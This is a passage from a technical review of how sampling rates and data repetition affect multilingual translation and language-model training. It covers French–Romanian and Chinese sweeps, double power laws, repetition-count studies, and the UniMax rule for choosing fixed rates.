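If a small task overfits at high sampling rates, the trade-off curve should bend back as that task's share increases. At first, a larger Romanian share improves Romanian and makes French slightly worse, as in any trade-off. Once Romanian overfits, increasing its share further makes both languages worse.

### French and Romanian on new sentences

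Xin and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated their comparison of fixed weights and multi-task optimisers on French and Romanian. Only the training losses formed a clear front, and the optimisers' results lay on it. On held-out data, models trained with fixed weights near (0.3, 0.7) did best on both languages.

Xin and colleagues do not say which weight belongs to which language, but they list Romanian first, so its weight is presumably 0.3. The result would make little sense if 0.3 were the French weight, because French has ample data, and a model that drew only 30% of its examples from French should not beat models that drew 70% or more. In the later sweep by Choi and colleagues, the best Romanian rate was also below half, at 40%.

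When Romanian makes up 30% of the batch, Xin and colleagues' run makes about 200 passes over the Romanian data and 7 over the French. The optimisers settled on nearly equal weights, and splitting the batch equally would mean about 333 Romanian passes. Their held-out results were significantly worse, but a developer could not have seen this from the training losses. Early stopping noticeably changed the French–Romanian results, but not the overall pattern.

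The claim that one setting is best on both languages is probably slightly simplified, because French should still gain a little when its sampling rate rises from 70% to 90%. In Choi and colleagues' sweep, a few sampling rates formed a short Pareto front. Xin and colleagues' front may have been so short that it looked like a single point.

### Cutting one dataset from 10 million pairs to 260,000

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of dataset size separately from that of language in *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, a study of over 200 translation models. They trained one set of models on English–French and English–Chinese, with 10 million sentence pairs each, and varied the sampling rate for Chinese from 10% to 90%. They then cut the Chinese data to a random 260,000 pairs and repeated the sweep.

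With 10 million Chinese pairs, the models formed an ordinary trade-off curve. With only 260,000 pairs, Chinese improved as its rate rose from 10% to 20%, then gradually got worse up to 90%. French got worse throughout, so raising the Chinese rate beyond 20% hurt both languages. The same thing happened when German, with 4.6 million pairs, replaced French.

By a rough estimate, the cut made training repeat the Chinese data far more often. Chen and colleagues limited each batch to 20,000 tokens. If a sentence pair takes about 30 tokens, a run of 100,000 steps draws about 67 million pairs. If 90% of those pairs are Chinese, the run passes over the large dataset about 6 times, but over the small one about 230 times.

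The experiment is also some evidence against the explanation that Chinese gets worse at high rates because the model trains on less French and so has less to transfer. French loses the same share of the batch in both sweeps, yet Chinese keeps improving in the sweep with 10 million pairs. Lost transfer could still contribute, because transfer matters more to a small task.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with three tasks, using 32 combinations of sampling rates. When all three had ample data, improving one task always made another worse. When one or more had little data, a small task and a large one improved together in some regions.

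### How much the sharpness measurements show

Chen and colleagues looked for further evidence of overfitting in the sharpness of their models, meaning how steeply the loss curves upwards around the trained parameters. Many researchers expect flatter models to generalise better, because a small mismatch between training data and new data then changes the loss less. Chen and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. They did this for parts of the last encoder and decoder layers in models trained on German and Hindi:

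| German : Hindi rate | German, encoder | Hindi, encoder | German, decoder | Hindi, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 90 | 21.80 | 30.96 | 32.96 | 42.98 |
| 50 : 50 | 11.87 | 20.12 | 25.88 | 33.59 |
| 90 : 10 | 10.43 | 14.48 | 23.88 | 27.86 |

Training with more German reduced the sharpness of the loss for both languages, as we would expect if heavy sampling of Hindi causes overfitting. This is weak support, because sharpness keeps falling as the Hindi rate drops to 10%, whereas Hindi translation gets worse at very low rates. Sharpness therefore doesn't reflect the harm from training too little on the small task.

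The general link between sharpness and generalisation is also doubtful. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compared 56 image transformers and found that sharpness had either almost no correlation or a negative correlation with test error. Across their experiments, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate.

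Another problem is that the trace can be arbitrarily large in a network that generalises well, according to an earlier proof discussed in *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025). Multiplying one layer's parameters by a constant and dividing the next layer's by it can change the trace while leaving every output the same. The paper instead proposes counting the directions in which the curvature is large relative to the strength of weight decay. Rescaling is less of a concern for Chen and colleagues, whose models share one architecture and training recipe. Even so, the cut in the Chinese data is much better evidence than the sharpness table.

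### The double power law

In the law that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to tasks with ample data, a higher sampling rate always lowers a task's loss. Chen and colleagues add a term that grows with the rate, so that the loss can turn upwards. For a task with D million sentence pairs and a sampling rate of p, their double power law is

Lᵢ(p, D) = (kp)^(−α) + (D^γ + b)(qp)^β + Mᵢ

The term (kp)^(−α) falls as p rises, because more of the model's capacity goes to the task. The term with β represents overfitting and grows with p. Its coefficient, D^γ + b, is larger for smaller datasets because γ is negative. Mᵢ is a constant that depends on the language and the model but not on the sampling rate.

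Chen and colleagues estimated the parameters in stages. They fitted the capacity term to French with 10 million pairs, assuming no overfitting. They then fitted the overfitting term to German with 260,000 pairs, and used larger German datasets to find how its coefficient changes with D. For their smallest model, which has 64 million parameters, this gave

Lᵢ(p, D) = (0.07p)^(−0.20) + (D^(−0.33) − 0.50)(1.18p)^1.21 + Mᵢ

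The table shows the values of this formula, leaving out Mᵢ:

| Sampling rate | Capacity term | Overfitting term, 260,000 pairs | Sum, 260,000 pairs | Sum, 10 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 0.08 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 2.35 | 0.18 | 2.53 | 2.34 |
| 30% | 2.17 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 2.16 |
| 40% | 2.04 | 0.43 | 2.47 | 2.03 |
| 70% | 1.83 | 0.84 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 1.74 | 1.14 | 2.88 | 1.70 |

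For the small dataset, the capacity term falls quickly at first and then slowly as the rate rises, while the overfitting term keeps growing. Their sum is lowest at a rate of about 34%. Chen and colleagues put the turn at 20% for the Chinese experiment, although they also give 40% to 90% as a range where both languages could get worse together. The curve is flat near its minimum, which makes the minimum hard to locate. According to the formula, any rate between 25% and 45% gives a loss within 0.03 of the lowest value.

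Their own German and Hindi results agree better with 34%. They trained models at five temperatures on 4.6 million German pairs and 260,000 Hindi pairs, and averaged three runs at each temperature. The Hindi rates below follow from the dataset sizes.

| Temperature | Hindi rate | German held-out loss | Hindi held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 5% | 1.41 | 3.20 |
| τ = 2 | 19% | 1.44 | 2.56 |
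| τ = 5 | 36% | 1.55 | 2.51 |
| τ = 10 | 43% | 1.60 | 2.59 |
| τ = 100 | 49% | 1.68 | 2.69 |

Hindi did best at 36%, and both languages got worse beyond that. Between 36% and 49%, Hindi loss rose by 0.18, but the law predicts a rise of only about 0.05.

At 10 million pairs, the overfitting coefficient is −0.03, so the overfitting term slightly lowers the loss. The coefficient changes sign at about 8 million pairs, probably because the fitting procedure assumed no overfitting at 10 million. The error is harmless at 10 million pairs but grows with the dataset. For the 40.9 million French pairs that Xin and colleagues used, the term would reduce the loss by 0.22 at a 90% rate, which has no sensible interpretation.

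The law also has no term for training length, which affects how many times examples are repeated. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reusing the fitted law only when the model and training settings, including the number of steps, stay the same.

Within those limits, the formula generalizes fairly well. In a three-language model with German held at a 10% rate, adjusting only Mᵢ was enough to fit the French and small-dataset Chinese curves. Chen and colleagues also tested the formula on ten languages translated into English, where it explained 86% of the variance in loss for small datasets and 92% for large ones.

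### Larger models

Chen and colleagues refitted only the two exponents for larger models. As the models grew from 64 million to 317 million parameters, α rose from 0.20 to 0.27 and β from 1.21 to 3.43. They conclude that larger models overfit small datasets more severely and are more likely to fall on the bent-back part of the curve.

The fitted numbers support only half of this. When the rate p is below 85%, 1.18p is less than 1, so a larger β makes the overfitting term smaller. With 260,000 pairs, the formula puts the best rate at about 34% for the smallest model and 52% for the largest. But past the best rate, the loss climbs faster in the largest model. Chen and colleagues also trained that model on 16 times as many tokens, using four times as many steps and batches four times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training length.

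Shaham and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they trained models of different sizes with the same batch size and maximum number of steps. Their data covered 15 languages, seven of which had fewer than a million sentence pairs. In the 11-million-parameter model, raising the temperature from 2 to 5 improved BLEU on all seven small languages and lowered it on the five largest, which is an ordinary trade-off. In the 176-million-parameter model, the same change lowered BLEU on the five largest languages and on six of the seven small ones. Gujarati, the smallest, fell from 14.2 to 12.3, and French fell from 39.3 to 37.7.

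This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion better than their own exponents do. A small model may have so little capacity that every language benefits from a larger share, while a larger model has enough to memorise the small datasets.

### Choosing rates with the law

Once the law is fitted, a developer can choose how much each language's loss matters and search for the sampling rates that minimise the predicted weighted total. The unknown constants Mᵢ don't affect which rates are best.

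When German and Hindi are given equal importance, the published formula sets Hindi's sampling rate at about 28%, between the rates for τ = 2 and τ = 5. The resulting models averaged 23.7 BLEU, 0.3 more than the best of the five temperatures. With four languages the gain was only 0.1. Chen and colleagues estimate that the method takes between a fifth and a half as much training as the alternatives. It needs one run instead of five temperature trials, and the gradient-based optimisers they tested took at least twice as long to train.

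Those figures exclude the sweeps needed to fit the law, so the saving depends on reusing the law. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the optimisers work. PCGrad's German and Hindi losses were 1.42 and 3.18, almost identical to those from proportional sampling, which suggests that it ran on proportionally sampled data and barely changed the balance between tasks.

The goal of a second test was the best possible Hindi translation, regardless of German. The law's rates gave 12.6 BLEU, compared with 12.2 at τ = 5, and Chen and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. But the law's best rate for Hindi is about 34%, and τ = 5 already gives 36%. According to the law, that change should lower the loss by only about 0.001, so it cannot account for the measured fall of 0.06. The law is more convincing as a way to find a reasonable rate with little compute than as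 a way to beat a well-chosen temperature.

### Settings with no conflict to balance

When the curve bends back, some sampling rates in a sweep produce models that are dominated by others in the sweep. Chen and colleagues call this "the collapse of Pareto front", though a front still exists, because any finite set of models includes some that no other model in the set dominates.

Where the curve bends back, the same change can improve both tasks. Lowering the Hindi rate from 49% to 36% improved both Hindi and German, so even a developer who values only Hindi would prefer the lower rate. In the four-language experiment, moving from τ = 100 to τ = 10 lowered the loss on all four languages.

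Pareto optimality is defined by comparing final losses, which correctly shows that task weights where the curve bends back are dominated but not why. A badly tuned learning rate can also produce dominated models, and it calls for a different remedy. An optimiser that balances training gradients would not necessarily help, because the training losses still trade off against each other.

### Telling under-training, interference and overfitting apart

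A high held-out loss can have any of three causes, and a developer needs more than that one number to tell them apart. It helps to split held-out loss into two parts:

held-out loss = training loss + gap

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) mixed 300 million tokens of symbolic music into general web text and trained billion-parameter language models on the mix. They modeled the training loss on music separately from the gap between training and test loss. The training loss fell as a power of the number of training tokens, and the gap grew as another power. A formula combining the two, fitted to mixes of up to 5% music, correctly predicted that a 10% mix would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes over the music.

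The split is more informative than the double power law, because Chen and colleagues fitted both terms of that law to held-out loss alone. It also shows that a growing gap does not prove harm, since held-out loss rises only when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls.

Together with the repetition count, the two losses give a practical test:

| Cause | Training loss on the task | Held-out loss on the task | Repetition count |
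|---|---|---|---|
| Under-training | Still falling | Falling with it | Usually low |
| Interference | Level, and higher than in a single-task model | Level, with a small gap | Low or high |
| Overfitting | Still falling | Rising | High for that task and model |

The single-task model should be the same size as the multi-task model and draw the same number of examples from the task, so that a lack of training is not mistaken for interference. The developer should calculate training and validation loss in the same way, without dropout or label smoothing, since these can raise the reported training loss and hide the gap between the two losses.

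For a small task, comparing the shared model's held-out loss with a single-task model's can be misleading, because the single-task model may overfit even more. Shaham and colleagues' 176-million-parameter model scored only 1.0 BLEU on Gujarati when they trained it on Gujarati alone. The shared model scored 12.3 at τ = 5, far above 1.0, but comparing neighbouring sampling rates shows that this is almost two points below its score at τ = 2.

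In the French–Romanian sweep, raising the Romanian sampling rate from 30% to 50% lowers Romanian training loss but raises held-out loss, while the number of passes over the Romanian data climbs from 200 to 333. The model is overfitting the Romanian data, and the remedy is to repeat it less, through a lower rate, a shorter run or more Romanian text. French training and held-out loss both rise over the same range, with only about 5 to 7 passes over the French data, so the cause there is under-training or interference.

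Romanian at a 10% rate is harder to diagnose. Its training and held-out losses are both higher than at 30%, which again suggests under-training or interference. A longer run would normally show which, but this one already makes 67 passes over the Romanian data, and doubling its length could cause overfitting before the answer is clear. A safer check is to train a Romanian-only model on the same 41 million draws and compare the training losses. If the Romanian-only model's loss is just as high, the shared model needs more training on Romanian, but if it is much lower, French is interfering.

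## How much repetition a small dataset tolerates in a mixture

A common rule in language modelling, that a model can train on the same data about four times with almost no harm, comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2023). Across 400 training runs, the paper compared models trained on repeated text with models trained for equally long on fresh text. For up to four passes, repeated text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. After that, each further pass helped less than the one before, until more training gained nothing. Sedova and colleagues summarise the same results as showing useful gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40.

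The four-pass rule marks the point where repeated text becomes noticeably worse than fresh text. Held-out loss can keep falling well beyond four passes, and a developer who has no more Romanian text cares more about how many passes give the lowest loss. The rule also comes from runs that repeated the whole dataset, whereas in a mixture only the small dataset repeats many times.

### Scarce text mixed with fresh text

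Sedova and colleagues trained over 2,000 language models, with 101 million to 805 million parameters, on a small dataset mixed with generic text that never repeated. The small datasets included German, French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers. In the main experiments, they cut a German collection to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, mixed it with English, and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. They tried 19 to 27 German sampling rates for each combination of model and dataset size. The best number of times to repeat the small dataset grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

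A control experiment used 60 billion German tokens, enough that no text repeated. At every training length, a higher German sampling rate always gave a lower German loss. This is strong evidence that when the German dataset is small, high rates make German worse because text repeats, not because the model sees less English.

Larger models overfitted sooner. With 100 million German tokens at a 20% rate, the largest models eventually got worse, while the smallest levelled off or kept improving. But the larger models reached a lower loss before it started rising, and with the best rate they did better than the smaller ones at every training length.

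Adding lower-quality text worked better than repeating the best text. In one test, the scarce data was the top 1% of a web collection by quality (26 million tokens), and the lowest loss after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80. A larger set from the 90th to 99th percentiles lowered the loss to 2.33. When all the sets were the same size, the highest-quality text performed best.

### Why the best count moves

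Sedova and colleagues write that repetition alone determines when overfitting starts, yet the best number of passes they find changes with training length, dataset size and model size. For a single model, these findings are compatible, because the best number can rise with training length even if overfitting always starts after the same number of passes. For example, 20 passes over 50 million German tokens would fill a run of 1 billion tokens and leave no room for English, but would take up only 10% of a run of 10 billion tokens.

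The length of a run similarly limits how often a large dataset can be repeated. A run of 10 billion tokens can make at most 10 passes over 1 billion German tokens, even if it trains on nothing else, so the best number of passes for a large dataset may be low only because the run is short.

Model size, however, changes when overfitting starts. Two models that sample the same German dataset at the same rate make the same number of passes over it in the same number of tokens, but the larger one still overfits first. The claim about repetition alone therefore holds only when model size is fixed.

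The larger models tended to overfit sooner, but they also trained for longer, so the effect of size is easy to miss in the number of passes. For 50 million German tokens, the best rate was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. Over full runs of 100 tokens per parameter, these rates give about 19 and 20 passes.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the two effects separately in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. As models grew, the best repetition count fell when training length was fixed, but rose slightly when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed. The best counts were about five for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text, all much lower than 20. But their scarce datasets had between a fortieth and a tenth as many tokens as the full training run. In one of Sedova and colleagues' experiments, the best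 count was also only about six when the scarce dataset was a seventeenth the size of the tokens processed so far.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, show how much the wrong repetition count can raise the loss. They made 100 million tokens of scarce text 80% of the training mix and did a separate, complete training run for each repetition count. At 520 million parameters, the best count was 8 for medical papers and 12 for court cases. Reusing the best counts from an 80-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 for medical papers and 2.49 for court cases, far more than the differences between good mixtures. The mix contained too little fresh text to do much to limit the overfitting.

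### A law for repeated data in a mixture

Sedova and colleagues turned their results into a formula for the scarce task's loss. It starts by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text. If the scarce dataset has D tokens and the run makes r passes over it, its value is

V = D × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeated passes lose value. The next step adds the generic text. If the scarce task has a sampling rate of p in a run of D_total tokens, the effective data is

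D_eff = (1 − p)D_total + vV

where v is the value of a fresh scarce token relative to a generic one. For a given model size, the predicted loss is

L = E + A / D_eff^α + cp

E is the floor on the loss, A and α describe how the loss falls as data grows, and cp is a penalty that rises with the scarce task's rate. A version for several model sizes adds a term that falls as models grow, and it also makes the data term larger for bigger models.

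Sedova and colleagues do not publish their fitted constants. The table below uses an invented v of 3.5 and r₁ = 15, which is close to the value Muennighoff and colleagues estimated for a single dataset. The run has 10 billion tokens, and the scarce dataset has 50 million tokens of German.

| German rate | Passes | Value of the German text (V) | English tokens | Effective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
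| 1% | 2 | 98 million | 9.9 billion | 10.2 billion |
| 5% | 10 | 388 million | 9.5 billion | 10.9 billion |
| 10% | 20 | 589 million | 9.0 billion | 11.1 billion |
| 20% | 40 | 744 million | 8.0 billion | 10.6 billion |
| 50% | 100 | 799 million | 5.0 billion | 7.8 billion |

Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, which fits the older rule. Twenty are worth 11.8, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. Effective data is highest when one more German token adds exactly as much as the English token it replaces. That happens when

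v e^(−(r − 1)/r₁) = 1, or r = 1 + r₁ ln v

With these numbers, the best count is 19.8. A positive penalty cp would lower it.

In this formula, 100 passes are a poor choice only because they displace 4 billion English tokens. During a run at a fixed rate, both parts of the effective data keep growing and the penalty stays the same, so the predicted loss can only fall. If the run at a 20% rate continued to 20 billion tokens, the number of passes would double to 80 and the effective data would rise from 10.6 to 18.8 billion. However, the measured loss curves in the same study turn upwards at high rates, so the law can describe diminishing returns but not overfitting within a run.

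The penalty may account for some of the harm from repetition, since runs with higher sampling rates also repeat data more. But the penalty is the same for a dataset of 50 million tokens as for one of a billion, even though the smaller one is repeated 20 times as often at the same rate.

Even so, accounting for repetition makes the predictions much better. Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of their training runs and tested it on the second half. The table gives the share of variance explained, with more weight on runs that repeated the scarce data heavily.

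| Law | German | Mathematics | Quality-filtered text | Wikipedia and scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repetition | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Treating repeats as fresh | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The law is also useful for choosing a rate. Its typical error for German was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 4 for the law that treats repeats as fresh. Rates chosen with it wasted a median of 26% of training tokens relative to the best rate, compared with 88% for the other law. Predicting a larger model from smaller ones worked less well. For German at 539 million parameters, the two laws explained 65% and 59% of the variance, and the rate chosen with the better one wasted 58% of the tokens.

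A law can describe the upturn if it includes a term that grows with repetition. For a model with N parameters, the simplest version that Wang and Kanamori tested is

L = A + B/√r + PNr

where A differs between model sizes. The second term falls with more passes and the third rises. The minimum is at r = (B/2PN)^(2/3), so a model eight times larger should make a quarter as many passes. Fitted to models of 35 million to 80 million parameters, the law predicted best counts of 9.7 for medical papers and 11.4 for court cases at 200 million parameters. The best measured counts were 11 and 12. At 520 million parameters, the same formula implies about 5 and 6, but the measured values were 8 and 12, so it exaggerates the effect of size over a longer extrapolation.

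### Repetition across many languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used the same saturating formula in a much broader study, with 774 experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and training data in more than 400 languages. Its law accounts for repeated text in the target language, in up to three other languages that often appear alongside it, and in all the remaining languages together.

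For models trained on one language, accounting for repetition helped mainly in predicting the largest models. The law that did so explained 88% of the variance there, compared with 68% for a standard law without repetition. On a random sample of runs, the standard law did slightly better, at 94% against 92%. For multilingual models, the share of variance explained rose from 64% to 98%. A version that counted only the target language's data reached 70%, so most of that gain came from counting the other languages' data.

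The fitted curves for Hindi and Swahili bend upwards as their data repeats, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to diminishing returns. Their law has no term for overfitting, so its fit cannot show whether repetition also did harm. In their early trials, dropout made little difference except for low-resource languages with repeated data.

### Arabic alone and Arabic with English

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this tolerance comes from mixing. In about 1,000 runs, they trained models on the same 200 million tokens of Arabic with and without English. They also compared mixing with tuning the learning rate and weight decay. The untuned runs used settings transferred from their smallest model. The table shows how many passes over the Arabic gave the lowest held-out loss, with that loss in brackets.

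| Parameters | Arabic only | Arabic only, tuned | With English | With English, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 27 (3.209) | 47 (3.169) | 20 (3.027) | 20 (3.025) |
| 600 million | 21 (3.144) | 39 (3.116) | 20 (2.870) | 20 (2.856) |
| 1.43 billion | 7 (3.089) | 23 (2.995) | 77 (2.692) | 50 (2.678) |

At 1.43 billion parameters, adding English cut the loss by 12.9%, while tuning the Arabic-only model cut it by 3.1%. With English added, tuning cut the loss by less than a further 1% at any model size. A 600-million-parameter model trained with English but not tuned also beat the tuned 1.43-billion-parameter Arabic-only model.

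Mixing improved loss more consistently than it raised the tolerance for repetition. It increased the best number of passes from 7 to 77 in the largest model but slightly lowered it in the two smaller ones. The targets for the mixed runs were 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 passes in total, so if 20 did best, the true optimum could be anywhere between 10 and 50. Still, the result shows that fresh English can lower Arabic loss a lot without extra passes over the Arabic.

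Jeha and colleagues describe English as a regulariser, and their tuned settings support this. When English was added to the repeated Arabic, the best weight decay fell from 2.5 to 0.25 at 600 million parameters and from 1.2 to 0.4 at 1.43 billion. With fresh English, most batches contain text that the model cannot have memorised from earlier passes, so it needs less weight decay. English may also teach the model things that help with Arabic. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated source, such as sensor readings, would help separate this transfer from the regularising effect.

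The smallest model, with 150 million parameters, did best when trained on Arabic alone. This is weak evidence that small models do not benefit from mixing, because the mixed runs at that size were limited to 2.3 billion tokens, while the Arabic-only model reached its lowest loss after 13.8 billion tokens, or 69 passes over the data.

The best Arabic share in the tuned runs fell from 0.33 at 380 million parameters to 0.14 at 600 million and 0.10 at 1.43 billion. The number of passes over the Arabic data still rose, because the runs also grew from 12.2 billion to 97.3 billion tokens. In the longest run, the best share of 0.10 gave 50 passes, while keeping to 20 passes would have required a share of only 0.04.

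Held-out loss understated how much adding English helped. Jeha and colleagues also tested the models on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions that they machine-translated into Arabic. At 1.43 billion parameters, with untuned settings and each model chosen by its held-out loss, adding English raised accuracy from 31.1% to 37.4%. Guessing would score about 25%. They estimate that adding English helped as much as having 3.2 times the Arabic data when judged by held-out loss, and 8.1 times when judged by the best accuracy on the benchmark.

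Their explanation is that the questions require facts that are mostly missing from the 200 million tokens of Arabic but present in the English data. Repeating the Arabic could not add those facts. The size of the gap is uncertain because it was measured on one benchmark, and questions translated from English may favour a model that learned the facts in English.

### The best rate for the scarce task alone

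Sedova and colleagues and Jeha and colleagues both mainly chose the rate that gave the lowest loss on the scarce language. Raising the rate past that point increases the loss on both languages, so the repetition count that is best for the scarce language is an upper limit on useful repetition. A developer who also cares about English will usually do better with a lower count.

How much lower depends on how the developer values each task. When Jeha and colleagues chose settings for English instead, the models below 1.43 billion parameters made at most two passes over the Arabic data, and their Arabic loss was high, especially for the smallest models. The conflict was milder in the largest tuned model, whose Arabic loss was 2.84 with the best settings for English and 2.68 with the best settings for Arabic.

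The German experiments show that a higher German rate reduces English accuracy. Sedova and colleagues tested the models with the lowest German loss on seven English benchmarks. As the German dataset grew from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the best German rate rose and average English accuracy fell, from 43.7% to 39.7% in the 101-million-parameter model and from 51.3% to 48.6% in the 539-million-parameter model.

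### Two scarce datasets

With two scarce tasks, one shared repetition count may not suit both. Sedova and colleagues trained 101-million-parameter models on a mixture of generic web text, Wikipedia text, and a set of scientific papers five times as large as the Wikipedia text. Sampling the two scarce sources in proportion to their size repeats them equally often, while sampling them in equal amounts repeats Wikipedia five times as often as the papers.

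Proportional sampling gave a lower average loss when both datasets were very small, and equal sampling did better when they were larger. With proportional sampling, the best number of passes over the scarce text was about 30 for the smallest datasets and below 7 for the largest. Part of that difference comes from the experiment's design, because the scarce text could fill at most 60% of a 30-billion-token run. The largest pair had 3 billion tokens, so it could be repeated at most six times.

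The law fitted to mixtures with one scarce dataset suggested 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. Using these separate counts worked better than using a shared count or any proportional mix in the sweep. The resulting model still did worse than models trained on just one of the scarce datasets with generic text, so some interference or loss of training time remained.

A wide range of repetition counts gave a loss at least as good as the best achievable with 10% less training, particularly for the smaller datasets. A developer can therefore often repeat the scarce task's data fewer times than is optimal for that task and give the spare training to another task, with only a small increase in the scarce task's loss.

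### Twenty passes or three hundred

Translation models seem to tolerate far more repetition. The best rates in the French–Romanian sweeps gave 200 to 300 passes over the Romanian data, and the best rate for Chen and colleagues' small Chinese dataset gave roughly 50.

Model size alone does not explain the difference, since Xin and colleagues' smaller translation model had 120 million parameters, close to the 101 million of Sedova and colleagues' smallest. The amount of data does not explain it either. At about 30 tokens per pair, the Romanian set has roughly 18 million tokens, less than half as many as the smallest German set. Chai and Xiong (2026) find in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter. By that measure, Romanian should tolerate less repetition than German did in a model of similar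 size.

Regularisation probably explains part of the difference. Choi and colleagues used dropout and label smoothing, whereas Sedova and colleagues used no dropout and only light weight decay. In Jeha and colleagues' Arabic-only runs, tuning weight decay and the learning rate raised the best repetition count from 7 to 23 in the largest model. A similar threefold increase would raise 20 passes only to about 60.

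The learning rate schedule also differs. Choi and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training, while Sedova and colleagues and Jeha and colleagues kept it constant to compare repetition counts within a run. However, Wang and Kanamori also lowered the learning rate and still found best repetition counts of only 8 to 12 at 520 million parameters, so the schedule alone does not lead to hundreds of passes.

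The nature of the task may matter more. A source sentence narrows down its translation, while a language model has to predict the next word of open-ended text. Li, Gu and colleagues found that domains with a lower held-out loss tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94 between that loss and the best number of repetitions. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that noisier answers reduce the best number of passes because the model starts fitting the noise sooner. If translations are more predictable than ordinary text, they should tolerate more repetition. But Chai and Xiong report that their more predictable sources lost value faster, so this explanation remains uncertain.

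The older rule also fails in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with the same amount of compute, repeating a smaller set of long, worked-out reasoning examples gave better results on downstream tasks than training on more distinct examples. These results measure task performance, which can keep improving after held-out loss has started to rise.

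Choi and colleagues' sweep started at 75 passes over the Romanian data. Training the same network at sampling rates that give 5 to 75 passes, with and without dropout, would show how much of its tolerance for repetition comes from regularisation and how much from the task.

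## Choosing a fixed rate from dataset size and training length

A developer who knows how many passes a model can make over a small dataset before overfitting can calculate a sampling rate from that number, the dataset's size and the length of the run. Temperature sampling uses only the dataset sizes, while UniMax, a rule proposed by Chung and colleagues, uses all three numbers. Newer methods apply similar limits while searching for the best mixture.

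### Why a temperature cannot limit repetition

Suppose a model trains on three datasets of 1, 10 and 100 units. The whole run covers 60 units, and the developer wants at most four passes over any dataset. The table shows how much training each dataset gets, with the number of passes in brackets.

| Rule | Small (1 unit) | Medium (10 units) | Large (100 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.5 (0.5) | 5.4 (0.5) | 54.1 (0.5) |
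| τ = 1.94 | 4.0 (4.0) | 13.1 (1.3) | 42.9 (0.4) |
| τ = 3.33 | 8.6 (8.6) | 17.2 (1.7) | 34.3 (0.3) |
| τ very large | 20 (20) | 20 (2.0) | 20 (0.2) |
| UniMax, at most 4 passes | 4 (4.0) | 28 (2.8) | 28 (0.3) |

A temperature τ of about 1.94 limits the small dataset to four passes. But τ also sets the balance between the other two datasets, so the large one gets more than three times as much training as the medium one, although neither is near that limit. Raising τ until those two get equal training would repeat the small dataset 20 times.

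The temperature formula also has no term for the length of the run. If the developer doubles the run to 120 units and keeps τ at 1.94, the model makes eight passes over the small dataset. To get back to four passes, the developer has to lower τ to about 1.45, which gives the large dataset almost five times as much training as the medium one.

### The UniMax rule

UniMax starts from a training budget and a maximum number of passes, N. Chung and colleagues measure the budget in characters, assuming four to a token. The rule has five steps:

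1. Sort the datasets from smallest to largest.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the datasets that have no allocation yet.
3. If that equal share comes to more than N passes over the smallest of them, give that dataset exactly N passes. Otherwise, give it the equal share.
4. Subtract the allocation from the budget and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next dataset.
5. Divide each allocation by the total to get the sampling rates.

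In the example, an equal share of 60 units is 20, but four passes over the small dataset use only 4. That leaves 56 units, or 28 each for the other two. Four passes over the medium dataset would use 40, so it can take 28, and the large dataset gets the same. The sampling rates are 6.7% for the small dataset and 46.7% for each of the other two.

With a budget of 120 units, the small dataset still gets 4. An equal split would now give the other two 58 each, which exceeds the medium dataset's limit of 40, so the large one gets the remaining 76. The rates become 3.3%, 33.3% and 63.3%. Above 444 units, four passes over all the data would not fill the run, so the rule can no longer keep every dataset within the four-pass limit.

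UniMax keeps its sampling rates fixed throughout training. Fixed rates can therefore avoid overfitting, provided that the developer knows the length of the run in advance and sets a low enough limit, N, on the number of passes through each dataset. Extending a finished run at the same rates would take the smallest datasets past that limit.

The limit gives the smallest tasks very low rates. With N = 1 and a budget of about a trillion tokens, UniMax gives each of the 21 largest languages in Chung and colleagues' updated corpus 3.22% of training. English gets the same share as Greek, although English has 80 times as much text. Yoruba gets about 0.01%, so fewer than one batch in ten contains any Yoruba. With an eighth of the budget, Yoruba's rate would be 0.06%.

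### UniMax on downstream tasks

Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with two temperatures in models of three sizes. They trained each for 250,000 steps with N = 1, so UniMax repeated no text. They then fine-tuned the models on TyDi QA, a set of questions written by native speakers of nine languages. These are the average scores, which combine two measures of how well an answer matches the correct one:

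| Parameters | τ = 1 | τ = 3.33 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 80.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| 3.7 billion | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
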